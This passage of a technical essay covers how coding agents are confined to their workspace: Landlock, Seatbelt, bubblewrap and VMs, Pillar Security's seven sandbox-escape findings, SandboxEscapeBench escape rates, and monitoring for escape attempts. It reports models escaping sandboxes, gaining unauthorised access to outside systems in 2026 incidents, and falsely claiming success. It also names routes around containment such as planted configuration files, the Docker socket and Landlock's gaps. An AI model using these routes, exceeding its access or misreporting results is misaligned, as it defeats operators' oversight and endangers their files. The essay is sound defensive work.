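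This argument shows only that a correct library is possible. `os.Root` and Wasmtime may still contain mistakes, and new functions bring more. `Chmod`, for instance, was not among the first eight operations in `os.Root`. Hard links and device files are a separate problem, because changing how a library walks a path cannot settle whether a shared file belongs to the workspace.

No published study has counted failures for each design. The nearest evidence is Rashidi's survey, which found that researchers test isolation and capability designs against attackers but almost never against each other on a shared benchmark. Totals from vulnerability databases would not show which design fails less often, because nobody knows how many programs use each one and a popular runtime gets far more scrutiny than a small file server. The case for handles therefore rests on what retries can achieve rather than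 on a measured failure rate.

Go's developers mishandled the trailing slash twice, even with many users to report the problem. A developer who writes a private version of the same path walk is likely to make similar mistakes and has fewer people to find them, so on Linux it is better to use `openat2` or a maintained library that uses it.

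## Rules the kernel enforces on the agent, and files the host later trusts

An agent with a shell can bypass path guards and libraries such as `os.Root`, so the limit has to apply to the agent's process and everything it starts. Most coding agents do this with one or more of Landlock on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, and private mounts that the bubblewrap tool sets up on Linux.

### A directory, a path or a view

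Landlock is a Linux security feature that lets any process restrict itself without administrator rights. As Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock*, a program first lists the kinds of operation its policy covers, such as writing or deleting files. It then adds rules, each allowing some of those operations in one directory and everything below it. The kernel refuses covered operations everywhere else. The program identifies each directory by an open descriptor, so the rule applies to the directory itself rather than to its path. A process can later tighten its policy but cannot loosen or remove it, and every process it starts inherits the policy.

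Suppose Ana's launcher allows reading everywhere and writing only below `project`, inode 500, and then starts the shell. Someone points the link `current` at `letters`, and a command opens `current/tax.txt` for writing. The kernel follows the link to inode 601, then checks that file and the directories above it for a rule that allows writing. It finds none, so the open fails. As with `openat2`, the agent gains nothing by switching the link at another moment.

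Linking the tax file into the workspace doesn't help the agent either. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page, a file may not gain access rights when a process links or renames it into another directory.

A Seatbelt profile is a list of rules, and the macOS kernel checks each operation against it. Each rule allows or denies an operation on one path, on everything below a path, or on all paths that match a pattern. Anthropic says that if a path Claude Code has to deny passes through a symlink, the sandbox also denies the file's real location, since a request for the real path might otherwise match no rule.

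Patterns also have an advantage, since they can cover files that do not exist yet. In Codex, a user can forbid reading any file whose name ends in `.env`, where projects often keep passwords. On Linux, however, Codex may have to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, to a depth that the user sets, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. That search would miss a file that Ana adds while a command is running.

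Bubblewrap changes what the process can see. It creates a mount namespace, fills it with chosen parts of the host's directory tree and starts the program there. The following command gives Ana's agent a shell with a narrow view:

```bash
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --tmpfs /home/ana --tmpfs /run --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --unshare-all --die-with-parent --new-session \
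      --chdir /home/ana/project bash
```

Later mounts cover earlier ones, so the order matters. The first option shows the whole disk read-only, the second line hides Ana's home directory and two shared directories behind empty ones, and the third puts her project back as writable. A link from the project to `../letters` is now broken, because `letters` has no path in this view. Compilers Ana installed in her home directory are hidden too, and she would have to add them back read-only.

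The three mechanisms would treat the same event differently. Suppose Ana renames `project` during a session and creates a new directory under the old name:

| | Landlock | Seatbelt | bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule attaches to | A directory and everything below it | A path or a pattern of paths | The set of mounts that the process can see |
| What happens to a write outside | The kernel refuses it | The kernel refuses it | The file has no path, or its mount is read-only |
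| Which directory is writable after the rename | The old one | The new one | The old one |

Bubblewrap normally depends on user namespaces, which Ubuntu has restricted by default since version 24.04 because they expose more of the kernel to attack. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap, not the commands it runs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page tells users to install bubblewrap and mentions a setting that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's exception is the better choice on a computer that runs other untrusted software.

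### What Landlock leaves open

Landlock cannot yet restrict every operation on files. The Linux kernel documentation lists `chmod`, `chown`, `utime` and `setxattr` among the exceptions. These change a file's permissions, owner, timestamps and extended attributes. An agent that runs under Ana's user ID could therefore make her letters readable to other users of the machine, even though Landlock stops it from editing their contents. This would be an escape, because changing permissions counts as writing. `stat` is another exception, so the agent can also learn the size of files it may not open. A read-only mount blocks the changes, and leaving a file out of the agent's view of the filesystem blocks `stat` as well, so Landlock and mounts work better together.

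A policy also does not affect files the process opened before applying it, so the launcher has to close leftover descriptors first.

Landlock had a version of the bind-mount flaw that Biederman described in 2015. After a directory is moved out of a bind mount, the kernel follows a different route up the tree when it looks for rules. On kernels without the fix, a process could gain rights by renaming or linking files in such a directory. The kernel now considers the rules on both the route up from the moved directory and the route up from the mount. The documentation advises most programs not to check for the fix, because a program that turned off its sandbox in response would be less protected.

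Many containers build their directory tree with OverlayFS, which merges several layers into one. Salaün warns that a rule on a layer has no effect on the merged tree, and vice versa, so a launcher must attach its rules to the tree that the agent will use.

Older kernels support fewer Landlock restrictions. Before the third version of its interface, Landlock could not stop a process from truncating a file, so an agent running on such a kernel can empty files outside the workspace. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever restrictions the running kernel supports, which is sensible for a program that restricts itself as a precaution. But someone who relies on the restrictions to leave an agent unattended needs to know that they work. The launcher should therefore check the interface version and refuse to start the agent if the kernel cannot enforce the policy.

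### Denying by default and allowing by default

A deny-by-default policy permits only the operations it lists, while an allow-by-default policy permits every operation except those it lists. If a system update adds an operation that neither policy lists, only the allow-by-default policy permits it.

If *P* lacks something, a build fails and a user complains, but an omission from *D* breaks nothing. The agent may be the first to find it, since it can try many operations with little effort. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands, collected from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

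Real policies mix the two. Landlock denies by default only the operations that the program lists as covered, and it permits the rest. Claude Code and Codex restrict writing but not reading by default, though users can now restrict both. Anthropic's setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted disks outside the working directories. OpenAI's documentation includes a profile that denies access to the whole disk, then allows the workspace and a minimal set of system files. Users who want to stop the agent from reading Ana's `tax.txt` need one of these.

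Restricting reads can break development tools, which may read from dozens of places. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on macOS, Codex adds a prepared list of permissions to restricted profiles so that common tools keep working. This avoids opening the system directories broadly, but someone has to maintain the list.

### What the current agents use

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt on macOS but use different mechanisms on Linux. Several of them add seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks chosen system calls. Seccomp cannot filter calls by the file a path leads to, so it supplements the other mechanisms.

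| Agent | macOS | Linux | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Shell commands, if the user has turned the sandbox on |
| Codex | Seatbelt | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | Built-in file operations and the commands that Codex runs |
| Cursor | Seatbelt | Landlock and seccomp, with bind mounts over hidden files | Terminal commands |

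Codex's setup on Linux resembles the command above. According to *Linux sandbox*, a description of its helper program, the helper mounts the whole disk read-only and then mounts the writable directories over it. Codex falls back on Landlock only for simpler policies, because this fallback could not keep a directory read-only or forbidden inside a writable one. Unlike Claude Code with its default settings, Codex refuses to run a command if it cannot enforce the policy on the platform.

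Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* announcement names Seatbelt as a sandboxing mechanism, and Plushcap's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, a summary of Cursor's engineering post, names Landlock and seccomp. According to a reply to Der_Simon's *Documentation feedback* on Cursor's forum, the agent's built-in file tools check a list of files the user wants hidden, while Seatbelt or, on Linux, an unreadable mount blocks sandboxed shell commands from accessing them. Cursor's *Run modes* documentation adds that commands can read and write in the workspace but have no network access unless the user's settings allow it.

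Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, can run in an isolated environment supplied by Docker. Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* introduced this environment as an experiment for Gemini CLI and Claude Code, with the user's current directory bind-mounted into it. Running the whole agent inside an outer boundary also evens out differences in protection between products. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* treats the container as the minimum and the agents' own sandboxes as additions, on the grounds that the sandboxes' guarantees are incomplete and vary between agents.

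### Separate kernels and shared folders

Landlock, Seatbelt and bubblewrap all rely on the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel can defeat them. gVisor reduces this exposure. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the confined program's system calls, so far fewer reach the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel and only a few virtual devices, and an agent would need to exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software to get out. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic uses gVisor for the Claude.ai website and a full virtual machine for Cowork, its desktop agent.

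An agent in a virtual machine still needs access to Ana's project. If she shares the directory, a program on the host looks up files by names the guest supplies, and the guest can change links along the path. That program is a trusted helper with the risks described earlier, and it needs to resolve names starting from a directory it holds open. Ana could instead copy the project into the machine and bring the changes back as a patch, which avoids the shared lookup.

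Neither arrangement affects what happens to the files afterwards. Cohen and Fogel (2026) compared 14 sandboxes, from containers to microVMs, in *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* and found that every kind could fail in some way. Whichever kind is used, the finished files return to the host, because producing them was the purpose of the work.

### Seven findings in four agents

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published a series about files that the host later trusts. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven ways out of the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor built around an agent. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that the sandbox allowed it to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or trusted its contents.

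Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four types. In the first, the sandbox allowed whatever it didn't block, and it failed to block something it should have. In the second, the sandbox let the agent write project configuration that functioned as code. In the third, a list of "safe" commands checked only the command's name and ignored what its arguments could do. In the fourth, a powerful service on the same machine accepted requests from the agent.

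| Product | Type | What went wrong | Outcome according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Allowing by default | The Seatbelt profile left system features available that could run code outside the sandbox | Google lowered the severity |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Local service | The agent could reach the control interface of Docker | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | Configuration as code | An editor extension ran a program from the project that the agent could change | Fixed, with an advisory |
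| Cursor | Configuration as code | The sandbox protected Git's settings by path and missed some of them | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Command judged by name | Codex treated a Git command as read-only when it was not | Fixed in 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty for high severity |
| Cursor | Configuration as code | Cursor ran automation settings that its agent had written | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
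| Antigravity | Configuration as code | The editor ran a task that its agent had defined | Google lowered the severity |

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but considered the flaws hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* relays a report that Google did not patch these flaws, but it also counts three vendors that issued patches. The four agents come from only three companies, so both claims can be true only if Google fixed Gemini CLI but not Antigravity.

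The precondition that Google cites is real, but sandboxes are meant for that situation. Developers routinely open repositories they have not read, and they would have much less need to confine the agent if they could be sure a repository held no hostile text. The precondition justifies a lower score than for a flaw that needs no user involvement, but it does not justify leaving the flaw in place.

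Pillar has a commercial interest in the monitoring that the series recommends, because it sells a product that records which files an agent wrote and which programs outside the sandbox then used them. The fixes, the advisories and OpenAI's bounty are independent evidence for the individual findings. The wider conclusion is weaker. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent able to write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place", but that would be true of every agent that does useful work. A sandbox that stops direct writes to Ana's home directory still forces an attacker to find a program on her machine that will act on the project's files.

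### Four replies and their costs

Vendors most often respond by protecting configuration files inside the workspace. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings, shell startup files, the configuration directories of two families of code editors, and Git's settings and hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). No user setting can exempt any of these paths. Cursor has a similar list, which now covers settings for Claude Code and the editor VS Code as well as its own. Codex makes the whole `.git` directory read-only, along with two directories for agents' settings. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too.

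To block writes to a file that does not exist, Claude Code on Linux puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session before that, the empty file stays, and later attempts to save settings there fail.

These rules also interfere with ordinary work. In Claude Code's sandbox, switching Git branches fails when it would replace a protected file, and the agent may then ask to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Codex requires an exception even for a commit, because it makes the directory where Git records commits read-only. Users who see many such requests will probably approve them with less care.

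A list of protected files also lets the agent write, by default, to anything else in the workspace, and each new development tool can bring another file that ought to be on the list. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, traces one of the Cursor flaws to automation settings stored in Claude Code's format, and points out that compatibility features can add such openings unnoticed. Other files cannot go on any list, because editing them is the agent's job. OpenAI warns that later tools or users may run build steps and scripts outside the sandbox. When Ana runs the project's tests in her own terminal, any code the agent wrote in them runs with her full access to her files.

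Running the host's tools under the same limits also covers the tests. Anthropic offers a version of its sandbox that wraps the entire Claude Code process, including the hooks and MCP servers that normally run outside, but Ana's editor and terminal are still not covered. A development container can hold those as well, so that the editor's extensions, the tests and the agent all see the same restricted file tree. But OpenAI cautions that if Codex runs without its own sandbox in such a container, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including the user's Codex credentials. Keeping an inner sandbox for the agent would help, but bubblewrap often fails to start in a container, and Anthropic says the setting that makes it work there considerably weakens security.

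Local services need separate restrictions because a service acts with its own permissions, not those of the program calling it. Programs on the same machine often communicate by connecting to a special file called a Unix socket. Docker receives instructions through one, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command with access to it effectively has access to the host. A read-only mount does not prevent a program from connecting to a socket, so the bubblewrap command above hides `/run`, where many services keep their sockets. Recent versions of Landlock can also block connections to named sockets created by programs outside the sandbox. In Codex, the list of permitted sockets is empty by default. In Claude Code on Linux, blocking sockets depends on the optional seccomp filter, so users should check that it is installed.

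An agent that cannot reach Docker cannot build or test containers, which many projects require. Claude Code's users can exempt Docker's commands from the sandbox, but Anthropic points out that some of those commands take their instructions from a file in the project. Claude can edit that file and then run the command outside the sandbox. Running a second copy of Docker in a virtual machine that contains only the project uses more memory and time, but it keeps the agent away from the host's copy.

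Ana can also review the changes before any tool on the host acts on them. OpenAI advises users to give the agent a separate branch, commit often and review the diffs as they would a colleague's. When the agent works in a directory that the host's tools watch, as it ordinarily does, this review comes too late for some files, because an editor may load a configuration file as soon as it appears. The agent has to work on a copy that those tools do not watch, and Ana has to merge the changes after reading them. She must also review files that Git is set to ignore, because a normal diff leaves them out.

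Rashidi describes YoloFS, a proposal to build this into the filesystem by holding an agent's changes in a staging area, where the user can accept or reverse them. Its designers examined 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent frameworks and found that users usually had to choose between unrestricted access and constant requests for approval. Staging replaces many small decisions with one larger one, but it does not make a change of several thousand lines any easier to judge.

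For a project with tests and build scripts, a single boundary around the whole development environment gives the most protection, because it is the only defense that covers code the agent is supposed to write. Protecting configuration files is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and blocks changes that would take effect without any action from the user. Docker's socket should always stay outside the boundary.

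### Did the filesystem limit fail?

Three of the seven findings are familiar types of failure. The Antigravity profile allowed operations it should have blocked. Docker's socket is a file, and a stricter policy could have stopped the agent from connecting to it. Codex evaluated a command by its text, but the command did something the text did not suggest, and path guards have the same weakness.

The four findings about configuration are harder to classify. In three of them, the policy allowed every write, and the kernel enforced the policy correctly. In the fourth, Cursor's policy forbade writes to Git's settings, but it identified those settings by path and so missed some. That finding resembles the errors of path guards, and a better rule could fix it.

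Arguably, filesystem confinement worked in the other three cases, and its users expected protection it doesn't provide. A rule about directories controls where an agent may put data. It doesn't control which programs will treat that data as instructions, and choosing different writable directories doesn't help as long as a program with wider rights follows instructions from files in one of them. The flaw in Claude Code's handling of symlinks (CVE-2026-39861) was different because the application itself wrote to a file outside the workspace, which a better lookup could have stopped.

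But the promise was that neither the agent nor another program acting on its behalf would touch an outside file. If Ana's editor runs a task that the agent wrote and the task deletes her letters, that breaks the promise, even if individual components worked correctly. Cursor was right to treat its cases as vulnerabilities in the product. The mistake was to assume that the agent could not affect the rest of the machine because the limit on its writing was sound.

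A usable specification therefore has to list both the writable directories and the programs outside the sandbox that run, load, or take settings or instructions from files in them. For a folder of plain data, the list of programs may be empty, and a kernel rule on the directory is then enough. For a software project, it usually includes the editor, Git, the test runner and Ana's own shell. The list also grows with the size of the workspace. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, which makes an entire development directory writable so that Codex can work without interruptions. Under such a setting, an agent working on one project can change the files of all the others, so the list has to cover every tool that anyone uses on any of them.

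## What changes when the attacker is an AI agent

An agent with a shell can create links, run programs in parallel and try again after a failure. Whether it escapes also depends on the model's ability to find a flaw, its persistence when attempts fail, and its inclination to cross the boundary. A model can be strong in one of these and weak in the others, and each affects a different premise of the earlier arguments.

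An agent's ability matters because confinement depends on correct code. Released path guards and handle libraries have both had bugs, often in a single forgotten function, and an agent that reads source code well may find that function before the maintainer does.

An agent's persistence matters wherever a design relies on escapes being unlikely. A small chance of escape per attempt protects the workspace only if the agent soon gives up, as calculated earlier for retries.

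Security arguments usually assume that somebody is attacking. With an AI agent, training and instructions affect how often that is true. If an operator runs *N* sessions, the agent tries to leave the workspace in a share *q* of them, and a share *s* of those sessions ends in an escape, the expected number of escapes is *N* × *q* × *s*. With a million sessions, an attempt in one session out of ten thousand, and a success rate of one half, that makes 50 escapes. Training can lower *q* but cannot guarantee that it is zero. If all of a design's premises hold, *s* is zero, and so is the expected number of escapes, whatever *N* and *q* are.

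### Eighteen planted weaknesses

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can escape from containers. In each of the 18 tasks, a model gets a shell in a container, usually with administrator rights inside it, and has to read one file on the host. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

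The researchers planted a known weakness in every task. Four were in the orchestration layer, which manages containers across machines, eight in the container runtime or its settings, and six in the kernel. The researchers told the model to escape, but not which weakness was present. The "host" was a virtual machine, so a model that got out of the container was still isolated from the researchers' real systems. A run counted as a success only if the model submitted the exact text of the file, and reference solutions confirmed that every task could be solved. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings.

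Each model had five runs per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each run. GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The large models did well on the two easiest levels, which consist largely of configuration mistakes and would take a specialist less than half an hour. On level 3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. No model in this first group solved any task on level 4 or 5.

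The 49% is the share of all Opus 4.5 runs that succeeded, or about 44 of 90. The paper also gives a figure of 56% for Opus 4.5, which appears to be the share of tasks it solved at least once. The paper does not define this figure, but it equals 10 of 18 tasks, and the paper compares it with the share of tasks that a later model solved at least once. If so, Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 44 of its 50 runs on ten tasks and in none of its 40 runs on the other eight.

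Success was therefore very uneven across tasks. If every run had had the same 49% chance, five runs per task would have solved about 97% of the tasks at least once. Repeating a run added little because most tasks were either well within the model's reach or beyond it, much like the earlier example in which half of all machines are immune to an attack. But five failures do not prove that a task is beyond a model, since a task with a 45% chance of success per run would still fail five times in a row one time in twenty.

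Longer runs helped more than the results of repeated runs might suggest. Across all tasks, the success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. This can happen if the effort the tasks require is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold increase brings a similar number of new tasks within reach. The trend need not hold for any single weakness, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating a weakness as safe because no model has exploited it at a given budget. Many runs cost about a dollar, so a defender can no longer assume that an attack is too laborious for anyone to try.

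In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which flaw was present. With small budgets, both models got much faster. With larger budgets, Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled, while GPT-5's changed little. Much of the difficulty for Opus 4.5, then, was finding the flaw. A public advisory gives similar help to an agent that can read it, so a known flaw on an unpatched machine is more dangerous than an unknown one of the same kind.

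These results were soon out of date. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and in April 2026 announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once. Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per run, forty times the earlier limit, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger budget. Mythos Preview still failed in 14 runs, about one in six if it had the usual 90.

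The kernel tasks also show a limit of the handle design. The zero chance of success applies only to attacks on the path walk, and an agent that exploits an unrelated kernel flaw can bypass `openat2`. Operators therefore also have to keep the kernel patched. They have a good reason not to give a shell to an agent that needs only file tools, since an agent without a shell has far fewer ways to reach a kernel flaw.

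### Models that give up and models that don't

The benchmark's records also show how long models kept trying. The table compares overall success with the share of failures in which a model stopped before using up its tokens.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Failures in which the model stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92.3% |
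| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 80.0% |

Haiku 4.5 never stopped early but still succeeded less often than GPT-5.2, which nearly always did. Persistence is clearly no substitute for ability.

Persistence may still explain some of the differences between models. GPT-5.2 did much worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Giving up could also explain part of the gap, as could reluctance, since GPT-5.2 initially refused four of the 18 tasks, more than any other model. The success rate combines skill, persistence and willingness, so a developer who trains a model to keep working on long tasks, as customers want, may raise its escape rate without teaching it anything about security.

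Limiting session length would have prevented only some of the escapes. Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, although more than a tenth of the successful runs by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100.

### Whether the agent tries

SandboxEscapeBench provides little evidence of how inclined models are to escape, because it instructed them to do so. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) gave models routine tasks instead. Recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases, and simple mitigations reduced this by up to 96%. Rates from such tests are not suitable estimates of *q*, because the tests are designed to tempt models to escape and ordinary work usually tempts them less.

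Agents also exceeded their intended limits in several real incidents in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests.

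*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the Claude incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues (motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task). According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI's disclosure names a previously unknown vulnerability.

All of these incidents happened during cybersecurity tests with the models' usual safeguards switched off, and they involved networks rather than directories, so they are weak evidence about how often a coding agent would try to leave its workspace. In Anthropic's four cases, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet, so they had no network barrier to defeat. The equivalent mistake with files would be a handle on the wrong directory or a mount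 that someone forgot to remove. An agent could then leave its intended limits without attacking path resolution, and perhaps without any sign that it had done so.

### What the tests do not cover

Marchand and colleagues caution that their success rates do not predict how often an agent would break out of a well-defended system. They had planted the weaknesses, nobody was monitoring for attacks, and the models did not need to be discreet. But the agents were also simple, with no web search and no memory between runs, and a more elaborate agent might do better.

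The benchmark does not cover path guards. It leaves out application flaws because they depend on the particular application, and a path guard is part of an application. Some tasks involve container runtimes, which have had many check-then-use flaws, but the published totals combine those tasks with others. Siren does not test path guards separately either. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), lists Siren's sandboxes as Linux namespaces, Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines. Neither test therefore shows how long an MCP file server's path guard would withstand a capable agent.

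A fair comparison of a path guard and `openat2` would test each with the same file tool, workspace, model and budget, inside an outer sandbox like the one in SandboxEscapeBench. The tester would count how often the model read a marked file outside the workspace. The test should include one workspace that stays unchanged and one that a shell can modify. Otherwise the result would not show whether the guard failed because it compared paths incorrectly or because the workspace changed between the check and the use.

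The 2005 attacks on repeated checks showed that a guard with this race was unsafe long before AI agents could look for it. An agent's ability matters more for mistakes that nobody has published yet, such as a search function without a containment check or a guard that fails to catch an unusual spelling of a path.

### Is a sandbox enough?

The incidents set off a dispute about whether isolation can contain capable agents. Some security specialists concluded that the sandboxes were poor. Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, argued in July that an openly available model from 2025 could have done this kind of thing in most networks with suitable software around it. He thought the events would surprise only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, had expected ordinary users, not the leading laboratories, to configure sandboxes badly, and suspects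 that the escapes reflect how those laboratories think about security.

Anthropic's misconfigured test environment and the easy tasks in SandboxEscapeBench fit this view. If the view is right, the remedy is the ordinary work of removing unnecessary access, checking the configuration and installing patches.

That work may not be enough. Dinaburg (2026) reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a model under test broke out of an ordinary virtual machine three times, even after updates. Schneier (2026) concludes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that such containment "won't work".

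According to Marchand and colleagues, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a tightly restricted container inside it. The second layer forces an agent to find a second flaw. But the chance that both layers fail is higher than the product of their separate chances of failure, because a model that can break one layer is more likely than average to be able to break the other.

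In a passage of *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* quoted by Willison, the cryptographer Green (2026) points out that agents in separate sandboxes had influenced one another through a shared channel. Green also warns there that personal agents linked by email or shared documents would create the conditions for a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one victim to the next.

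Confining each agent more strictly does not solve Green's problem, because the channel is intentional. A shared directory can be such a channel. If two agents have separate workspaces but can both write to the same package store, one can leave text there that the other later reads, without either agent breaking its limits. This resembles the problem in Pillar's findings, except that the program that trusts the file is another agent. An operator can give each agent its own copy of the store, or mount a shared copy read-only and let a separate process update it. Where agents have to exchange files, the receiving agent needs to treat them as untrusted, which no filesystem rule can ensure.

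Others emphasize the models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that AI safety researchers have largely seen the incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They present their own view as a middle ground between that one and the cybersecurity community's. In a September 2026 article for the news site Techdirt, Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human traits to software and obscures other important issues.

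Anthropic's argument for containment does not depend on settling this. In the post on containing Claude that Willison summarised, the company divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents receive more access. A boundary limits that damage whatever the cause. Anthropic's example, which Willison quotes, is that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it.

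The same reasoning applies to Ana's tax file. If the file is not mounted in the agent's view, a flaw in a file tool that runs in that view cannot expose it, and neither can a planted instruction or the model's bad judgement. Only a flaw in the boundary, or a helper outside it, could expose the file. The list of mounts therefore deserves more attention than the wording of the agent's instructions.

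In the product *N* × *q* × *s*, halving the agent's inclination, *q*, reduces the expected number of escapes as much as halving its chance of success, *s*. But a low *s* is more dependable because it rests on code that the operator can inspect and repair, while anyone who can put text in front of the agent may be able to raise *q* for that session. Ptacek's emphasis on sound sandboxes is therefore the better guide for direct escapes from a directory. It does not answer Green's point about shared channels, because a stronger sandbox leaves those channels open.

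### The same skills in defence

Agents can also find these flaws for the people who fix them. The September 2026 report on a file server's unchecked search came from automated work, and an unreleased Anthropic model found the last path strings in runc's setup code. During the development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four ways out that the researchers had not intended and then closed.

At about a dollar a run, an operator can afford to test a configuration before using it for working agents, and to repeat the test after every change. The test needs an outer sandbox because the inner one may fail. A clean result shows only that this model found no escape with this budget, so the operator should repeat the test when a stronger model appears, even if the configuration has not changed.

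A person or another program has to verify what the agent reports. In the failed runs that Marchand and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success 86.7% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 66.7%, while Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 never did. A maintainer who receives many reports can lose more time to false ones than the real findings save. The benchmark avoids this problem by requiring the model to give the exact contents of a file, which it could not otherwise know. Tests for a file tool can place a similar marker outside the workspace.

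Defenders can also watch for failed attempts, some of which are easy to notice. In the longer benchmark runs, models sometimes crashed the container or the virtual machine around it. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 20 of the 31 failures by Claude Opus 4.6. The median crash came early, 11% of the way through the record of the run. The researchers counted crashes as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act.

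But the models in the benchmark had no reason to avoid detection, so an agent trying to stay hidden might cause fewer crashes. Failed attempts to win a race against a path guard are also much harder to notice than a crash.

A handle design gives the defender a clearer signal. Whenever `openat2` returns `EXDEV`, the error for an escape, the file tool can record the request, session and time. Harmless absolute symlinks cause the same error, so one refusal means little, but refusals across many different operations in one session are worth investigating. The log can be incomplete, because the kernel has already blocked the attempts in it. It is mainly useful for showing that an agent is looking for an escape, which may mean that somebody planted instructions in the project or that the agent will try other, less protected routes.

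Agents can also report weaknesses directly if operators give them a way. O'Rahilly and Kaviani include a reporting tool among their mitigations. For a file tool, the report could simply be a message that the workspace contains a link or mount the agent did not expect. It would go to someone who can correct the problem while the agent continues with the rest of its task.

Searching old records can reveal what live monitoring missed. After its first search overlooked an incident from January 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The same two stages would suit file access, with a simple filter for paths outside the workspace followed by a closer review of the matches. This works only if the log records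 the file the program actually opened, not just the path it requested.

Detection also depends on how people respond to warnings. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw suspicious activity by an agent in late May 2026, but the company did not act until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a server. An operator who logs refused paths should therefore decide in advance how many refusals will suspend a session and who may restart it.
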